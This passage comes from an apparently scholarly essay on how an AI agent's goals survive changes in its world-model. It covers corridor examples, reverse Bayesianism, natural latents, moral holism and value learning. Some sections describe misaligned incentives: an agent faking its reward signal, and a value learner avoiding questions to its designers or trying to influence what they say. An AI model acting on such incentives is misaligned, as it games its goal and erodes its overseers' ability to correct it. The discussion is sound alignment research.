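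In the old corridor, the third place was both two steps from the left end and one step from the right end, so the goal did not need to specify which description was meant. In the longer corridor, the two descriptions pick out different places, and the map favours the one that is one step from the right end. If the programmers had wanted the agent to wait outside the third door from the entrance on the left, it would now wait outside the wrong door.

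The map favours the fourth place because a step right from there leads to the right end, as it did from the old third place. The middle of the new corridor has no good match. Treating it as the old third place would predict that one step right leads to the right end, and treating it as the old second place would predict that one step left leads to the left end. Both predictions are false, so the best map matches the middle partly to each. Even with this map, using the old model to predict a step right from the middle gives a probability of only 0.36 to the place where the agent will actually be. The method matches places by how well they support predictions, but the programmers may have wanted the agent at the third place for a different reason.

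A translation can also preserve the order of outcomes and still change what the agent does. Suppose each step further right was worth one more point, so that the old values were (0, 1, 2, 3). The translated values are (0, 1, 1.495, 2, 3), and further right is still better. If the agent must choose between the fourth place for certain and a coin toss between the third and fifth, it takes the toss, because the fourth place is worth 2 points and the toss is worth about 2.25 on average. If the programmers had instead extended their scale to (0, 1, 2, 3, 4), both options would have been worth 3 points and the agent would have been indifferent.

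De Blanc observed that translating a state into the other model and back nearly recovers the original. This holds for the two end states, but the middle state comes back as itself with a probability of only 0.276.

In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems by Peter de Blanc*, a 2011 discussion on the online forum LessWrong, one reader thought it premature to look for an algorithm when the choice of ontology raises so many unsolved philosophical problems. Another asked why de Blanc had used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is not symmetrical, since *D*(*P* ‖ *Q*) generally differs from *D*(*Q* ‖ *P*). The complete criterion, however, stays the same if the two models are swapped along with their maps. The choice of divergence still needs a justification, because another measure might put the middle place somewhere else, and de Blanc gave no reason to think that the agent's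 goal is a basis for preferring one measure to another.

### Goals that need no translation

An agent would not need a map if its goal referred only to things that no change of model affects, such as its sensor signals. AIXI, a theoretical agent designed by Marcus Hutter, has such a goal, since it tries to maximise the numbers it receives through a reward channel. De Blanc rejected such goals because an agent might manipulate the signal instead of changing its surroundings. For example, a machine that scored camera images could put a photograph of a full warehouse in front of its camera instead of filling the warehouse.

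Stating a goal in terms of signals also forces the programmers to settle the question about the third place themselves, because no later discovery would change what their instruction requires. They could tell the agent to touch the right end and take one step left, or to touch the left end and take two steps right. Both instructions lead to the third place in a corridor of four, but to different places in a corridor of five.

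The agent could also keep its old ontology forever. Some critics doubt that a standard Bayesian agent can do anything else. Such an agent starts with probabilities for every hypothesis it can express, and if its goal uses the same vocabulary, it cannot abandon that vocabulary. If its ontology is wrong, it either becomes more and more confused or finds a way to describe its observations in the old terms. Its goal still applies in both cases, though perhaps not as its designers intended.

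Suppose the agent in the corridor can't conceive of a fifth place but thinks one step in ten might fail. It walks right from the left end and, after two steps, sees neither end. It knows the first step succeeded because it left the wall, so it gives a probability of 0.9 to being at the third place. If it had reached the same spot from the right end, it would give that a probability of only 0.1, because it would expect two steps left to have taken it to the second place. If its goal is to stand at the third place, the middle of the corridor is worth 0.9 or 0.1 to it, depending on which way it came.

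The agent has avoided the crisis, but it still has to translate its goal. It does this through its probabilities for the old places, which serve the same function as φ. Those probabilities depend on its assumption about failed steps, which nobody chose with the goal in mind.

### How people cope

In *Ontological Crisis in Humans*, Wei Dai (2012) imagines a robot whose job is to find loose change around the house. Its model of the world contains coins, furniture, people and pets. A prankster replaces this with a model based on particle physics, and the robot crashes because its utility function takes a list of everyday objects as input, which the new model doesn't provide.

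People have learned particle physics and kept functioning. According to Wei Dai, this is because we keep our old models, in which the self, other people and inert matter are basic, and use physics only for particular problems. We therefore never have to decide which patterns of particles constitute pain. Wei Dai doubts that this will keep working if minds can one day be copied in vast numbers or merge into groups with no clear boundaries, and suggests that there may be no principled way to translate our values into a new model.

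A reader of the post replied that our everyday concepts already refer to the physical world, because the world produces our picture of it through a definite process. We can combine this process with the one that takes us from the picture to a value judgment, and so evaluate the world as physics describes it. For the robot, the particles in a room would count as a coin if its old perceptual system would classify them as one. This gives the robot a φ without a search for the best match, but it also preserves the old system's mistakes and gives no guidance in situations where that system would not have worked.

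People also disagree about which changes are crises. LessWrong's encyclopedia gives the loss of faith in God as a clear human example. Wei Dai objects that the believer's model has hardly changed, since it still contains people and matter, and only the number of gods has dropped to zero. But the severity of the crisis must also depend on the goal. The physicists' machine that was supposed to keep the aether motionless had to delete only the aether from its model, and this left it with nothing to do.

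### Rescuing what one values

Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* recommends that, by default in such cases, an agent that discovers that something it values consists of something else should value that other thing instead. It imagines a species that values warmth for its own sake and then discovers that heat is the disordered motion of particles. Some members might despair, believing that warmth does not really exist. According to Arbital, they should conclude that the moving particles are the warmth, and feel about them as they always felt about warmth.

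The rule works well when the old concept corresponds neatly to something in the new model. A paperclip maker that discovers atoms can go on valuing paperclips, which it now understands as arrangements of atoms. The rule is harder to apply when the new model splits an old concept in two. If the species had valued the heat of chili peppers and the heat of a fireplace as the same thing, it would find that they are quite different. It could then value both, or change its mind about one of them.

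Suppose instead that the species had explained heat as a fluid called caloric and had come to value the fluid. It could look for the nearest thing to caloric in the new physics, which might be electricity. Arbital suggests starting again from the feelings about warmth that people had before anyone thought of caloric. A believer who defined goodness as whatever God wants could likewise return to the moral feelings that preceded the definition.

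A machine may have no earlier attitude to return to when its model of the world changes. The species had a feeling about warmth before it had a theory, but the machine's designers may have given it only the sentence about the aether. Designers who suspect that their physics is wrong would have to tell the machine why they want the aether kept still, in addition to giving it the goal.

Arbital presents the rule as advice that logic does not require anyone to follow. An agent that stopped caring about warmth would be just as consistent as one that valued particles in motion, and neither would want to become the other. A confused agent that wants only to be consistent therefore has no reason to prefer either. The argument for rescuing warmth relies on feelings the confused agent still has. People have such feelings, but an artificial agent might not.

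### Keeping old preferences by axiom

Economists have a formal theory of agents who discover possibilities they had never considered. *Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni and Vierø, 2013) gives the example of Columbus, who could not have included the discovery of a new continent among the possible results of his voyage. An agent like Columbus has to add possibilities, which ordinary Bayesian learning cannot do because it only rules them out.

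In the theory, an agent knows of certain acts and certain consequences, and a state specifies which consequence each act would have. Two acts and two consequences give four states. If the agent discovers a third consequence, there are nine states. If it discovers a third act instead, there are eight, because each old state splits in two.

Karni and Vierø add two axioms about discovering consequences to the usual axioms of expected utility theory. The first is that the agent ranks gambles over the old consequences as it did before. The second is that if two acts differ only in what they lead to in the old states, the agent also ranks them as before. It follows that the agent's new utility function agrees with the old one wherever the old one applied. The agent also keeps the same relative odds for any two old states *s* and *s*′:

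π(*s*) / π(*s*′) = π\*(*s*) / π\*(*s*′),

where π and π\* are its probabilities before and after the discovery.

For example, if the old states had probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25 and the agent now gives a total of 0.2 to new states, the old ones get 0.6 and 0.2, which keeps their ratio at three to one. The theory doesn't determine how much probability the new states should get or what utility a new consequence should have.

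That gap limits how much the theory can help with goals. In a later paper, Karni and Vierø quote the economist Kelvin Lancaster's 1966 complaint that, under standard consumer theory, knowing all of someone's preferences among existing goods gives us no information about their preferences once another good appears. They reply that their theory provides some information, because attitudes to risk and relative odds carry over. But a paperclip maker that discovered a new kind of clip could not use the theory to decide whether to make it.

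The preferences about old consequences survive because the axioms require them to. An agent that discovered a new continent and lost interest in gold would violate the first axiom, so the theorem would not apply to it. *Confidence in the Prior and Reverse Bayesianism* (Schipper, 2025) reports that experiments have not refuted the axiom. But the tests by Ma and Schipper only made people aware of additional outcomes in some lotteries, which is a much smaller change than learning that the world is not made of what they thought it was.

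Schipper also questions why the odds should stay the same after a discovery that shows the agent's whole picture was defective. Suppose an agent gives a weight of 0.9 to even odds and 0.1 to odds of two to one, and acts on whichever has more weight. After a discovery, the even odds might be compatible with ten ways of filling in the new details, each with a weight of 0.09, and the other odds with only one, with a weight of 0.1. The agent would now act on odds of two to one, because that one way has more weight than any of the ten. Even a small doubt about the old model can therefore lead to a large change after a discovery.

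The theory also assumes that every old consequence remains in the new model, an assumption that fails in the worst crises. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) allow a discovery to rule out some old states, so an agent could learn that there was never any chance of keeping the aether still. It would then keep its preference for doing so, but no act could satisfy it.

Another extension, by Karni and Vierø (2016), concerns agents who expect to make discoveries they can't yet describe and assign a utility to whatever they might find. Designers could use this to influence how a machine approaches its next crisis. A machine that assigned such discoveries a low utility would have a reason to avoid research that might force it to revise its model.

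### Concepts that every good model must contain

Karni and Vierø assume that the old concepts survive, while Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask under what conditions they must. Quine pointed out that two models can make all the same predictions with completely different internal structures, so agreement about observations does not guarantee that one agent can translate its concepts into another's. Wentworth and Lorell look for concepts for which it does.

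Wentworth and Lorell imagine two Bayesian agents, Alice and Bob, who give the same probabilities to two observations, *X*₁ and *X*₂. Each explains the observations with a latent variable, something the agent does not observe directly, such as the bias of a coin. The latent must account for any connection between the observations, so once Alice knows the value of hers, learning *X*₁ does not change her probabilities for *X*₂. The same holds for Bob. Wentworth and Lorell call this condition mediation.

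Alice wants to be sure that anyone who knows the value of Bob's latent can work out the value of hers, whatever latent Bob has chosen. It has been proved that she can be sure of this if and only if her latent also satisfies redundancy, which means that its value can be worked out from either observation alone. A latent that satisfies both conditions is called a natural latent.

If Alice can work out the value of her latent from either observation alone, that value is information the two observations share. Bob's latent must contain all such information, or the observations would still be connected after he knew it. So his latent determines hers. Conversely, Bob can use *X*₁ itself as his latent, because once he knows *X*₁ he has nothing more to learn from it about *X*₂. If Alice's latent must be recoverable from Bob's even then, it must be recoverable from *X*₁ alone. The same argument applies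 to *X*₂.

One of their examples is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. Two well-separated portions of the gas have the same temperature, and we can determine it almost exactly by measuring either portion in detail. Once we know the temperature, we can learn practically nothing more about one portion by studying the other. Temperature is therefore approximately a natural latent.

De Blanc's agent, which had to keep a region at a certain temperature, is therefore in a better position than it seemed. If its quantum model predicts the two portions of the gas as well as its classical model did, and explains the connection between them, the quantum model must determine the temperature even if it doesn't include atoms. There is also only one way to map the new latent to temperatures, at least for situations that are possible under the agent's models, because each value of the latent goes with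 a single temperature. A goal about the position of one particular atom would not be protected in this way, because only one portion of the gas carries that information and a new model could leave it out of its latents.

The theorem also holds approximately. In another example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times and notes whether most flips came up heads, then repeats this with the same coin. The two results will usually match. On average, someone who has seen only the second batch has 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first result, compared with one bit for a fair coin toss. The theorem implies that someone who knows the coin's bias has at most about 0.12 bits.

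An average like this may be less reassuring for a goal than for a prediction, because it covers the situations an agent expects to observe, and an agent with a goal can bring about situations that used to be very unlikely. "Shaped like a paperclip" and "able to hold paper" agreed almost perfectly until the paperclip maker used up the paper. Two concepts that differ by a tiny fraction of a bit today could lead to completely different worlds if an agent pursued them hard enough.

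Agents also tend to replace a model because the new one predicts better, and then the two models don't meet the theorem's condition that they agree. The theorem doesn't apply to de Blanc's agent, for example, because the four-place corridor takes three steps to cross and the five-place corridor takes four. Wentworth and Lorell require agreement only about the two chosen observations, so scientists can apply the theorem to the parts of the world that the old theory predicted correctly. But in the online discussion of *Natural Latents*, they acknowledge that the theorem can fail if the predictions agree only approximately, though another version of their theory avoids this. A reader there adds that people often care about things that ordinary sensor readings don't determine.

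Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation reaches a similar result in a different way. *Condensation* explains the theory with an information desk where clerks answer visitors' questions from a set of notebooks. Each notebook is tagged with the questions it helps answer, and a clerk has to fetch every notebook with a relevant tag. Putting shared material in a separate notebook helps keep the pile small. For example, questions about fluids and questions about populations can share a notebook on differential equations. Eisenstat proved that any two nearly optimal ways of organising the notebooks use nearly equivalent concepts.

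The result depends on which questions visitors ask. If visitors had only asked the paperclip maker how many clips it had, its notebooks would not need to distinguish clips that work from clips that merely have the right shape. Its designers would need that distinction, because they also wanted to know whether the clips would hold their documents together. The theorem does not guarantee that two agents with different questions can translate each other's concepts.

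### Whether choosing a map is choosing a goal

If an agent could use any map from new states to old ones, it could give itself almost any goal. Suppose the worst old state has a utility of 0 and the best has a utility of 1, and let *V* be any new goal that gives each new state a value between 0 and 1. If φ translates each new state *s* into the best old state with probability *V*(*s*), and otherwise into the worst, then *U*∘φ is exactly *V*. A paperclip maker could therefore pursue staples without altering *U*, by translating a world full of staples into a world full of paperclips.

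Any protection that translation offers comes from the restrictions on φ. De Blanc's criterion does restrict φ, because it compares the models without using *U*. The agent therefore can't choose a map on the grounds that it makes the goal easier to achieve, as a machine might if it counted clips too small to hold paper. But the criterion also doesn't account for the goal's purpose, and the agent in the corridor ended up one place to the right of the third door.

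Some goals translate the same way whichever reasonable map we choose from the old model to the new one. The goal of reaching the right end of the corridor survives because any such map takes the old right end to the new one. The goal of avoiding both ends also survives, with the three inner places each getting a value of about 1, as does the temperature goal where the theorem about natural latents applies. But for a goal like standing at the third place, or maximising mass after Einstein, two defensible maps give different rankings, so choosing between them means choosing part of the goal. The agent can't use its goal to make this choice, just as the paperclip maker couldn't use its goal to choose between two readings of "paperclip".

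De Blanc suggested that programmers could do the translation before turning the agent on. They would list all the ontologies the agent might come to believe in, probably as variations on a common pattern, and translate the goal into each. It would then have a complete utility function from the start, and learning would change only how much weight it gave to each ontology.

Suppose the agent in the corridor is told in advance that there are either four or five places. Its goal is to stand at the third. It has taken two steps from the left end and sees neither end. If *q* is its probability that there are five places, staying has an expected value of (1 − *q*) + 0.496*q*, and taking another step right has an expected value of *q*. It will stay if *q* is below about 0.665 and step right if *q* is higher. Its behaviour changes as it learns, but the values it assigns to the places in each corridor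 stay the same, so by Chalmers's test its goal is the same.

This is the most secure form of translation, but it works only for ontologies the programmers thought of. It also leaves them a choice, since they still have to approve a map for each. De Blanc noted that a similar gap can arise even in a single model, if the programmers assign utilities to only some states and expect the agent to generalise to the rest. The paperclip maker did not need new physics to reach a world without paper. Programmers who care which door the agent waits at would have to check the translated values one place at a time, and if they found 0.496 for the middle of the corridor, they should ask what they wanted the third place for.

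## Testing goals together with beliefs

A programmer who asks what the third place in the corridor was for treats the goal as something that could be mistaken. The methods considered so far all try to keep a goal fixed while the agent's beliefs change. The remaining option is to let the agent revise its goal along with its beliefs, and to protect at most the standard it uses to judge revisions. This works only if something can count against a goal, as a failed prediction counts against a theory.

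### White's extension of holism to ethics

Quine doubted that anything could count against a moral standard in this way. In *On the Nature of Moral Values* (1978), he regretted the "methodological infirmity" of ethics compared with science. Scientists can check a prediction against what nature does, but people can judge an act only by the moral standards they already have.

Morton White, who had been Quine's colleague at Harvard, thought that holism should cover moral beliefs too. Sinclair (2011), in *Morton White's Moral Pragmatism*, discusses White's main example, which starts from three statements:

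1. Anyone who takes a human life does something wrong.
2. A certain woman ended the life of the fetus in her womb.
3. A living fetus is a human being.

The first is a moral principle, the second a factual claim and the third a classification. Together they imply that the woman did something wrong. Suppose she feels that she did not. White compares her to a chemist who expects litmus paper to look red and sees green. The chemist has to give up some belief, but the color doesn't determine which. Likewise, the woman can reject the principle, the factual claim or the classification. In theory, she can even reject the logic that connects them to the verdict.

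In this example, the third statement serves as a bridge belief because it helps determine what the principle applies to. White therefore allows a feeling about one case to change either a principle or its application. Pihlström (2011), in *Morton White's Philosophy of Culture*, notes that on White's view a person can also dismiss the feeling and keep all three statements, just as a chemist can decide that the paper only looked green.

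Quine replied that ethics lacks observation sentences. These are sentences such as "It's raining" and "That's a rabbit", which nearly all speakers accept or reject on the spot when they witness the same thing. He considered "That's outrageous" as a possible moral example, which perhaps everyone would say on seeing someone steal a wreath. But people also apply it to acts that are outrageous only because of facts that some witnesses don't know. Witnesses who see a man pour medicine down a sink may not know whether he is tidying up or destroying a neighbour's only supply. Quine concluded that moral verdicts depend too much on unshared information to test a theory the way observations do.

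White answered that the difference is one of degree, as Quine had admitted. Physicists who say "That's green" because an instrument shows a certain wavelength also rely on information most people lack. And if only most speakers have to agree on an observation sentence, "That's outrageous" may qualify as one in clear cases.

Sinclair partly agrees with both Quine and White. Quine later accepted that all observation sentences depend on theory to some extent, so he could not exclude moral ones for that reason alone. The test is whether a child can get a good start on learning the sentence from what they see and hear. Sinclair thinks "That's outrageous" fails this test but "That's bad" passes, because parents can teach it much as they teach "It's raining". However, White relied on feelings of obligation, which by his own account people come to have through their moral beliefs. Sinclair therefore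 thinks such feelings can support a moral judgment but can't provide an independent check on it. In *Quine on Ethics*, Alican (2021) defends Quine's original verdict against White and other critics.

Observation can also bear on moral beliefs without any moral observation sentences. In *Neopragmatist epistemology for ethics and the sciences*, Müller (2020) describes someone who believes that the gardener never does wrong and that killing is always wrong. Together, these beliefs imply that the gardener has not killed the cook. If we then see the gardener kill the cook, we know that at least one of these beliefs is false. Müller adds that a person who is sure enough of both could reasonably doubt a detective's evidence against the gardener.

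Müller's example shows that moral beliefs can conflict with facts, but the facts don't determine whether to give up the belief about killing or the belief about the gardener. Most people would give up the belief about the gardener because they have a firm view about killing that doesn't come from the gardener's behaviour. The paperclip maker may have no such independent view. If all its verdicts about what to make come from its goal, none of them can conflict with the goal. White's account applies to the machine only if the machine has another source of verdicts, such as its designers' remarks or reactions like those a child learns to express with "That's bad". The machine also has to let those verdicts count against its goal, which leaves open why it does so.

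### Hume's dilemma

Petersen argues that an agent seems unable to learn a final goal. If the paperclip maker changes its final goal for a reason, it must have judged the old goal by some further standard, which was already its real final goal. If it had no reason, the change was arbitrary, and it didn't learn anything. Petersen calls this Hume's dilemma because it supports Hume's view that beliefs can't change a goal unless some other goal is already in place.

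Petersen's *Machines learning values* (2020) restates the argument in terms of error. A system learns by comparing how it is doing with how it should be doing. AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess, learned to value its queen because players who keep their queen tend to win. It gives up the queen when doing so leads to a win. But it measures its mistakes by whether it wins, so it could not learn from any game that winning was the wrong aim.

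A Humean could say the same about the woman in White's example. If she gives up her principle because of her feeling, she must already have cared about having principles that fit her feelings, so her deeper aim has not changed.

Yet people seem to learn what to want. In *A Christmas Carol*, Ebenezer Scrooge starts out hoarding money and ends up spreading good cheer, and most readers think he has learned something. A Humean can say that he always wanted to be happy and has found a better way. But Petersen quotes Aristotle's remark that calling happiness the chief good is a platitude until someone says what happiness is. Scrooge's old aim was so vague that nearly all of what he learned was what that aim required.

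Specificationism is the view that part of practical reasoning is making vague ends more precise. On this view, there is no sharp line between finding the means to a vague end and deciding what the end is. When a paperclip-making machine asks whether a clip has to be usable, it is specifying its goal. A defender of insulation would try to prevent this as a reinterpretation of the goal, but a specificationist would treat it as reasoning, which the machine can do well or badly.

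### Coherence as a guide

Petersen suggests that the machine can specify its goal by looking for coherence, a standard that can influence its reasoning but is "too formal to count as a goal itself". An agent that reasons this way tries to fit together all its beliefs and desires, any of which it may revise. If its goal both requires and forbids clips shorter than 20 nanometres, it has to change one of these requirements. If it wants to make clips from a material that doesn't exist, it has to choose another material.

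Petersen compares this to seating guests at a wedding. The planner scores how well each pair of guests gets along and looks for the arrangement with the highest total. No guest's place is fixed in advance. Similarly, someone who wants grapes that seem out of reach may look for a ladder or stop wanting the grapes, depending on what else they believe and want.

In the later paper, Petersen concedes that we could call coherence the agent's true and unchanging final goal, which would mean that Hume's dilemma still holds. But even then, the agent couldn't pursue coherence without other desires to make coherent, and the result would depend on which desires it started with and how strong they were.

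Another of Petersen's examples shows how much depends on their strength. The decision theorist Howard Raiffa had to choose between staying at Columbia University and moving to Harvard. He and his wife scored the two options on ten objectives. Petersen imagines just three, with these scores:

| | Research | Comfort | Culture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard | 7 | 8 | 4 |
| Columbia | 5 | 6 | 9 |

Harvard wins by 67 to 61 if research, comfort and culture have weights of 5, 3 and 2, but Columbia wins by 69 to 61 if the weights are 3, 3 and 4. Either set of weights gives a coherent plan. Petersen doesn't think the choice between them is arbitrary, since one balance might make the Raiffas happier. After calculating the scores, the couple spent a week acting as if they had decided, to see how they slept. White had this kind of test in mind, in which a feeling could overturn a calculation. The paperclip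 maker would have no comparable feeling to learn from unless its designers had provided one.

Coherence also doesn't rule out terrible goals. The philosopher Christine Korsgaard has defended the Kantian idea that anyone who acts on a consistent policy is committed to morality. Allan Gibbard replied that we can imagine a perfectly coherent Caligula who wants as much suffering in the world as possible. He has no conflicting desires and no false beliefs about how to cause pain, so seeking coherence would not change him. *Coherence and Models for Moral Theorizing* (2014) makes the same point about theories. A moral theory can meet every requirement of coherence and still produce no verdict that people find attractive.

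The paperclip maker could likewise become coherent by adopting either reading of "paperclip", or by ceasing to care about anything. A speaker in a discussion published by the Future of Life Institute points out that completely flat or very simple preferences easily reach reflective equilibrium, in which a person's preferences agree with their preferences about those preferences. An agent that sought only coherence could therefore resolve any conflict in its goal by becoming indifferent to the outcome.

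To prevent this, the agent would have to give weight to keeping its existing desires, just as Quine's believers prefer systems of belief that continue their earlier ones. This would give the goal some protection, but it would protect Caligula's goal equally. Without such weight, reflection might lead anywhere. *Why should ethical anti-realists do ethics?* describes this worry for people who define moral truth as whatever they would conclude after reflection. Their inquiry could veer towards "maximize bricks!" and, if it kept going that way, this would be the right answer by their definition.

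Petersen accepts that Gibbard's objection makes the Kantian argument controversial, and offers another argument from coherence to ethics. An agent that makes plans needs its future selves to cooperate. Software can copy and divide itself, so a superintelligence would see no deep difference between a future self that pursued its goal and a distinct successor that did. Petersen infers that it would also see itself as the successor of its designers, and would try to keep its goal coherent with theirs. If its goal was to make paperclips, it would ask why its designers wanted them and conclude that they wanted useful ones. If it went on to include the goals of everyone connected with its designers, it would be reasoning ethically. Petersen puts the chance that superintelligences would automatically become ethical at about 30 per cent.

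The step from successors to designers is the weakest part of this argument. An agent that wants paperclips has a reason to make sure its successors want them too, because more paperclips will result, but it has no similar reason to adopt its predecessors' goals. In a later paper, Petersen points out that evolution rewarded our ancestors for eating, having sex and caring for their young in ways that led to reproduction, but he does not infer that reproduction is our true final goal. A paperclip maker might likewise understand its designers' purpose without being moved by it.

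### Value learning

Designers who want the machine to follow their purpose can make that purpose the standard by which it judges readings of its goal. Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, proposed a design of this kind, now known as value learning. The agent considers many possible utility functions and gives each one a probability of being correct. It then chooses the action with the highest expected value across all of them. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, writes the expected value of an action *a* in a form equivalent to

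EU(*a*) = Σ *P*(*w* | *e*, *a*) Σ *P*(*C*(*U*) | *w*) *U*(*w*),

where the first sum runs over possible worlds *w* and the second over utility functions *U*. *P*(*w* | *e*, *a*) is the probability of a world given the agent's evidence *e* and the action, and *C*(*U*) means that *U* is the correct utility function.

Armstrong defines a moral fact as one the agent has been programmed to treat as relevant to its morality, so "correct" need not refer to any moral truth. The designers must therefore supply a criterion for how facts about the world bear on which function is correct. In an example of Bostrom's that Petersen discusses, the criterion is to realise the values described in a certain envelope. The agent can then learn what it is supposed to want by finding out about the person who wrote the letter inside.

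Suppose the paperclip maker is considering two utility functions. *U*₁ counts every clip-shaped object, and *U*₂ counts only clips that someone could use. Plan A makes ten clips but leaves only enough paper to use one of them. Plan B makes four clips and leaves enough paper to use all four.

| | Value by *U*₁ | Value by *U*₂ | Expected value if *P*(*U*₁) = 0.7 | Expected value if *P*(*U*₁) = 0.2 |
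|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 10 | 1 | 7.3 | 2.8 |
| Plan B | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

At first the machine gives *U*₁, the count of shapes, a probability of 0.7, and it prefers plan A. It then reads old letters in which its designers complain about loose documents. It lowers the probability of *U*₁ to 0.2 and switches to plan B. The two plans are equally good when the probability of *U*₁ is one third.

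When the paperclip maker weighed two readings of its goal earlier, nothing determined what would make one of them right, but here the criterion does. Petersen quotes Bostrom as saying that learning changes "only the AI's beliefs about the goal". For any completely described world, the criterion gives the same probabilities to *U*₁ and *U*₂ before and after the machine reads the letters. The machine only learns more from them about which world it is in, so its goal has stayed the same by Chalmers's test.

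Value learning therefore accepts the first half of Hume's dilemma. The agent can revise its view of what to make because it has a further goal that it doesn't revise, which is to satisfy the criterion. Petersen still thinks it fair to call this learning, since the agent is making a vague goal more precise. A vague goal may also be safer than a precise one. An agent that doesn't yet know what the envelope contains has little reason to harm people, because doing so would probably go against the values described inside.

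### Answers that a learner would rather avoid

A value learner unsure about its goal usually has a reason to find out more, as the paperclip maker did when it could read a letter from its designers. But Armstrong shows that a badly chosen criterion can give an agent a reason to stay ignorant.

In Armstrong's example, an agent can either bake one cake or cause three deaths. It thinks each is equally likely to be what it should value, and it can ask someone which is right. It has worked out that the answer will be "cake", so asking will leave it with one cake, worth 1. If it doesn't ask, it will remain evenly split and cause three deaths, which it values at 0.5 × 3, or 1.5, so it decides not to ask.

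The agent can predict the answer but does not change its values until it hears it. The paperclip maker could have the same fault if its criterion were whatever its designers say when it asks them. Suppose it is sure they would say that only usable clips count, but it hasn't asked, so its probability for *U*₁ is still 0.7. Asking would lead to plan B, worth 4, while not asking lets it carry out plan A, worth 7.3. The problem doesn't arise if the criterion is instead what is written in a letter in a sealed envelope. If the machine is sure the letter says "usable clips", its probability for *U*₁ is already close to 0, and it prefers plan B whether or not it opens the envelope.

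Armstrong's remedy is to require that no action can change the agent's expectation about which utility function is correct. A Bayesian's expectations about ordinary hypotheses already meet this requirement. An experiment may raise or lower the probability of a hypothesis, but the average of the possible new probabilities, weighted by how likely each is, equals the present probability.

Even that requirement is not enough. Suppose the cake agent can make three of the easy option or one of the hard one, but doesn't yet know which is which. It expects that if it asks which option is right, someone will name the hard one. On average, the answer leaves cake and death equally likely to be right, so the requirement holds. But asking would reduce what the agent expects to achieve from 1.5 to 1, so it would prefer not to hear the answer. The expectation therefore has to stay the same given any fact,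 including the fact that cake is easy.

*Reward function learning* contrasts a learning process that an agent can influence with one that it can't, like a list it can read but not edit. The difference matters because the agent does better by its own measure if the correct function is easy to satisfy. If only usable clips count, the paperclip maker can achieve at most 4, but if shape is enough, it can achieve 10. Petersen calls the resulting danger "thinkful wishing". It reverses wishful thinking, because people adjust what they want to fit the facts, as when someone decides that grapes out of reach were probably sour.

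### Whether the criterion can be reinterpreted

A sealed envelope protects the criterion from the machine's influence, but the machine still has to understand the criterion. If the letter reads only "make as many paperclips as possible", the machine won't learn from it whether useless clips count. If the letter adds that clips must be usable, the machine must decide what "usable" means. It also needs bridge beliefs about which envelope its designers meant and what language they were writing in. Totschnig's point that the terms of any goal depend on theories that could be wrong applies equally to the terms of a criterion.

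Petersen also considers the criterion of doing what humans would find most rewarding, which the agent has to infer from people's behaviour and reports. Suppose psychologists came to distinguish between what people seek and what they enjoy. People might buy clips by the box because they want to have plenty, but get satisfaction only from the ones they use. The agent's evidence could then support a probability of 0.7 for *U*₁ if "rewarding" refers to what people seek, and 0.2 if it refers to what they enjoy. It would follow plan A on the first reading and plan B on the second. The original criterion need not favour either reading, just as the Newtonians' goal did not favour one kind of mass.

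The machine could assign probabilities to the two readings of the criterion, but it would need another criterion for what makes a reading correct. The terms of that criterion would need interpreting too. Adding more criteria postpones the problem, and the designers have to stop adding them at some point.

They could build the last criterion into the way the machine learns instead of stating it as a belief. Tamminga and Verhaegh answered Katz's paradox about standards of revision in this way. According to Pihlström, White similarly treated holism as a rule for testing beliefs, so no experience can refute it while people follow it. But White compared the rule to a law that legislators can change, and thought a very powerful argument could justify giving it up. Both answers concern who or what can replace the standard, but don't settle how an agent should apply a standard that mentions envelopes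 or rewards.

Even so, a criterion that refers to the designers' purpose has an advantage over one that refers only to paperclips. As long as the designers are alive and the machine treats what they say as evidence of their purpose, they can correct its reading of the criterion as well as its reading of "paperclip". For example, they can tell it that by "rewarding" they meant what people enjoy. But Armstrong's warning applies here too. The designers' remarks must be evidence of a purpose that the machine can't alter. If the remarks themselves made a reading correct, the machine would have a reason to influence what the designers said.

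### Whether an intelligent agent needs a valid goal

Totschnig has a second argument against fixed goals, which doesn't depend on reinterpretation. An agent with a general understanding of the world would also understand what goals are. It would know that a goal has authority only if some higher value or principle supports it, and is otherwise irrelevant. So it would pursue a goal its designers gave it only if it considered that goal valid. Totschnig considers this argument incontrovertible.

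Which goals would count as valid depends on where values come from, and philosophers disagree about that. Totschnig distinguishes four main positions on the source of values: the objective world, the agent's own reason, its evolution, or its subjective will. He argues that we should expect a general AI to change its original goal whichever position is correct. He says people already do this when they change the direction of their lives because they have come to see the source of value differently.

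Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, answers a similar argument by Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon, who hold that a superintelligence able to reason about ethics would see that it should not kill everyone for the sake of paperclips. Häggström's reply, the finality argument, is that a paperclip-making AI wondering whether it would be better to preserve ecosystems can judge only by its present goal, so it will usually keep that goal.

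The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such an intelligent machine couldn't see past its narrow view and recognize that ecosystems matter more than paperclips. Häggström's reply repeats the first half of Hume's dilemma. He said that if the machine did this, its goal must always have been to make paperclips only until it found something worthier by some deeper measure.

Häggström also denies that the machine would be failing to understand something. Take a program whose only goal is to win at Go, and the statement that killing all humans has negative utility. If "negative utility" means fewer wins for the program, and the killing would not affect its wins, then the statement is false, and a more intelligent program is less likely to accept it. If the term instead means something independent of the program's goal, such as more violations of the Ten Commandments, the program could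 agree that killing everyone has negative utility without having a goal of avoiding it. As far as Häggström knows, every aspect of intelligence could serve some goal, and he suggests that all intelligence may be instrumental.

If moral realism is true, there are moral facts that don't depend on anyone's goals. Häggström leaves open whether any sufficiently intelligent agent would discover these facts, and whether discovering them would change what it wanted. Totschnig's argument needs a similar step from knowing something to wanting something different, because an agent can know that people consider a goal invalid unless a higher value supports it and still not care whether its own goal is valid in that sense.

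His premise about support also fits some goals better than others. Someone who works for a political party because they value justice has a reason to leave if the party becomes unjust. The premise is harder to apply to terminal goals. If a terminal goal needs support from a higher value, we can ask what supports that value. The chain has to end in something the agent accepts without further support, which a Humean would call the agent's terminal goal.

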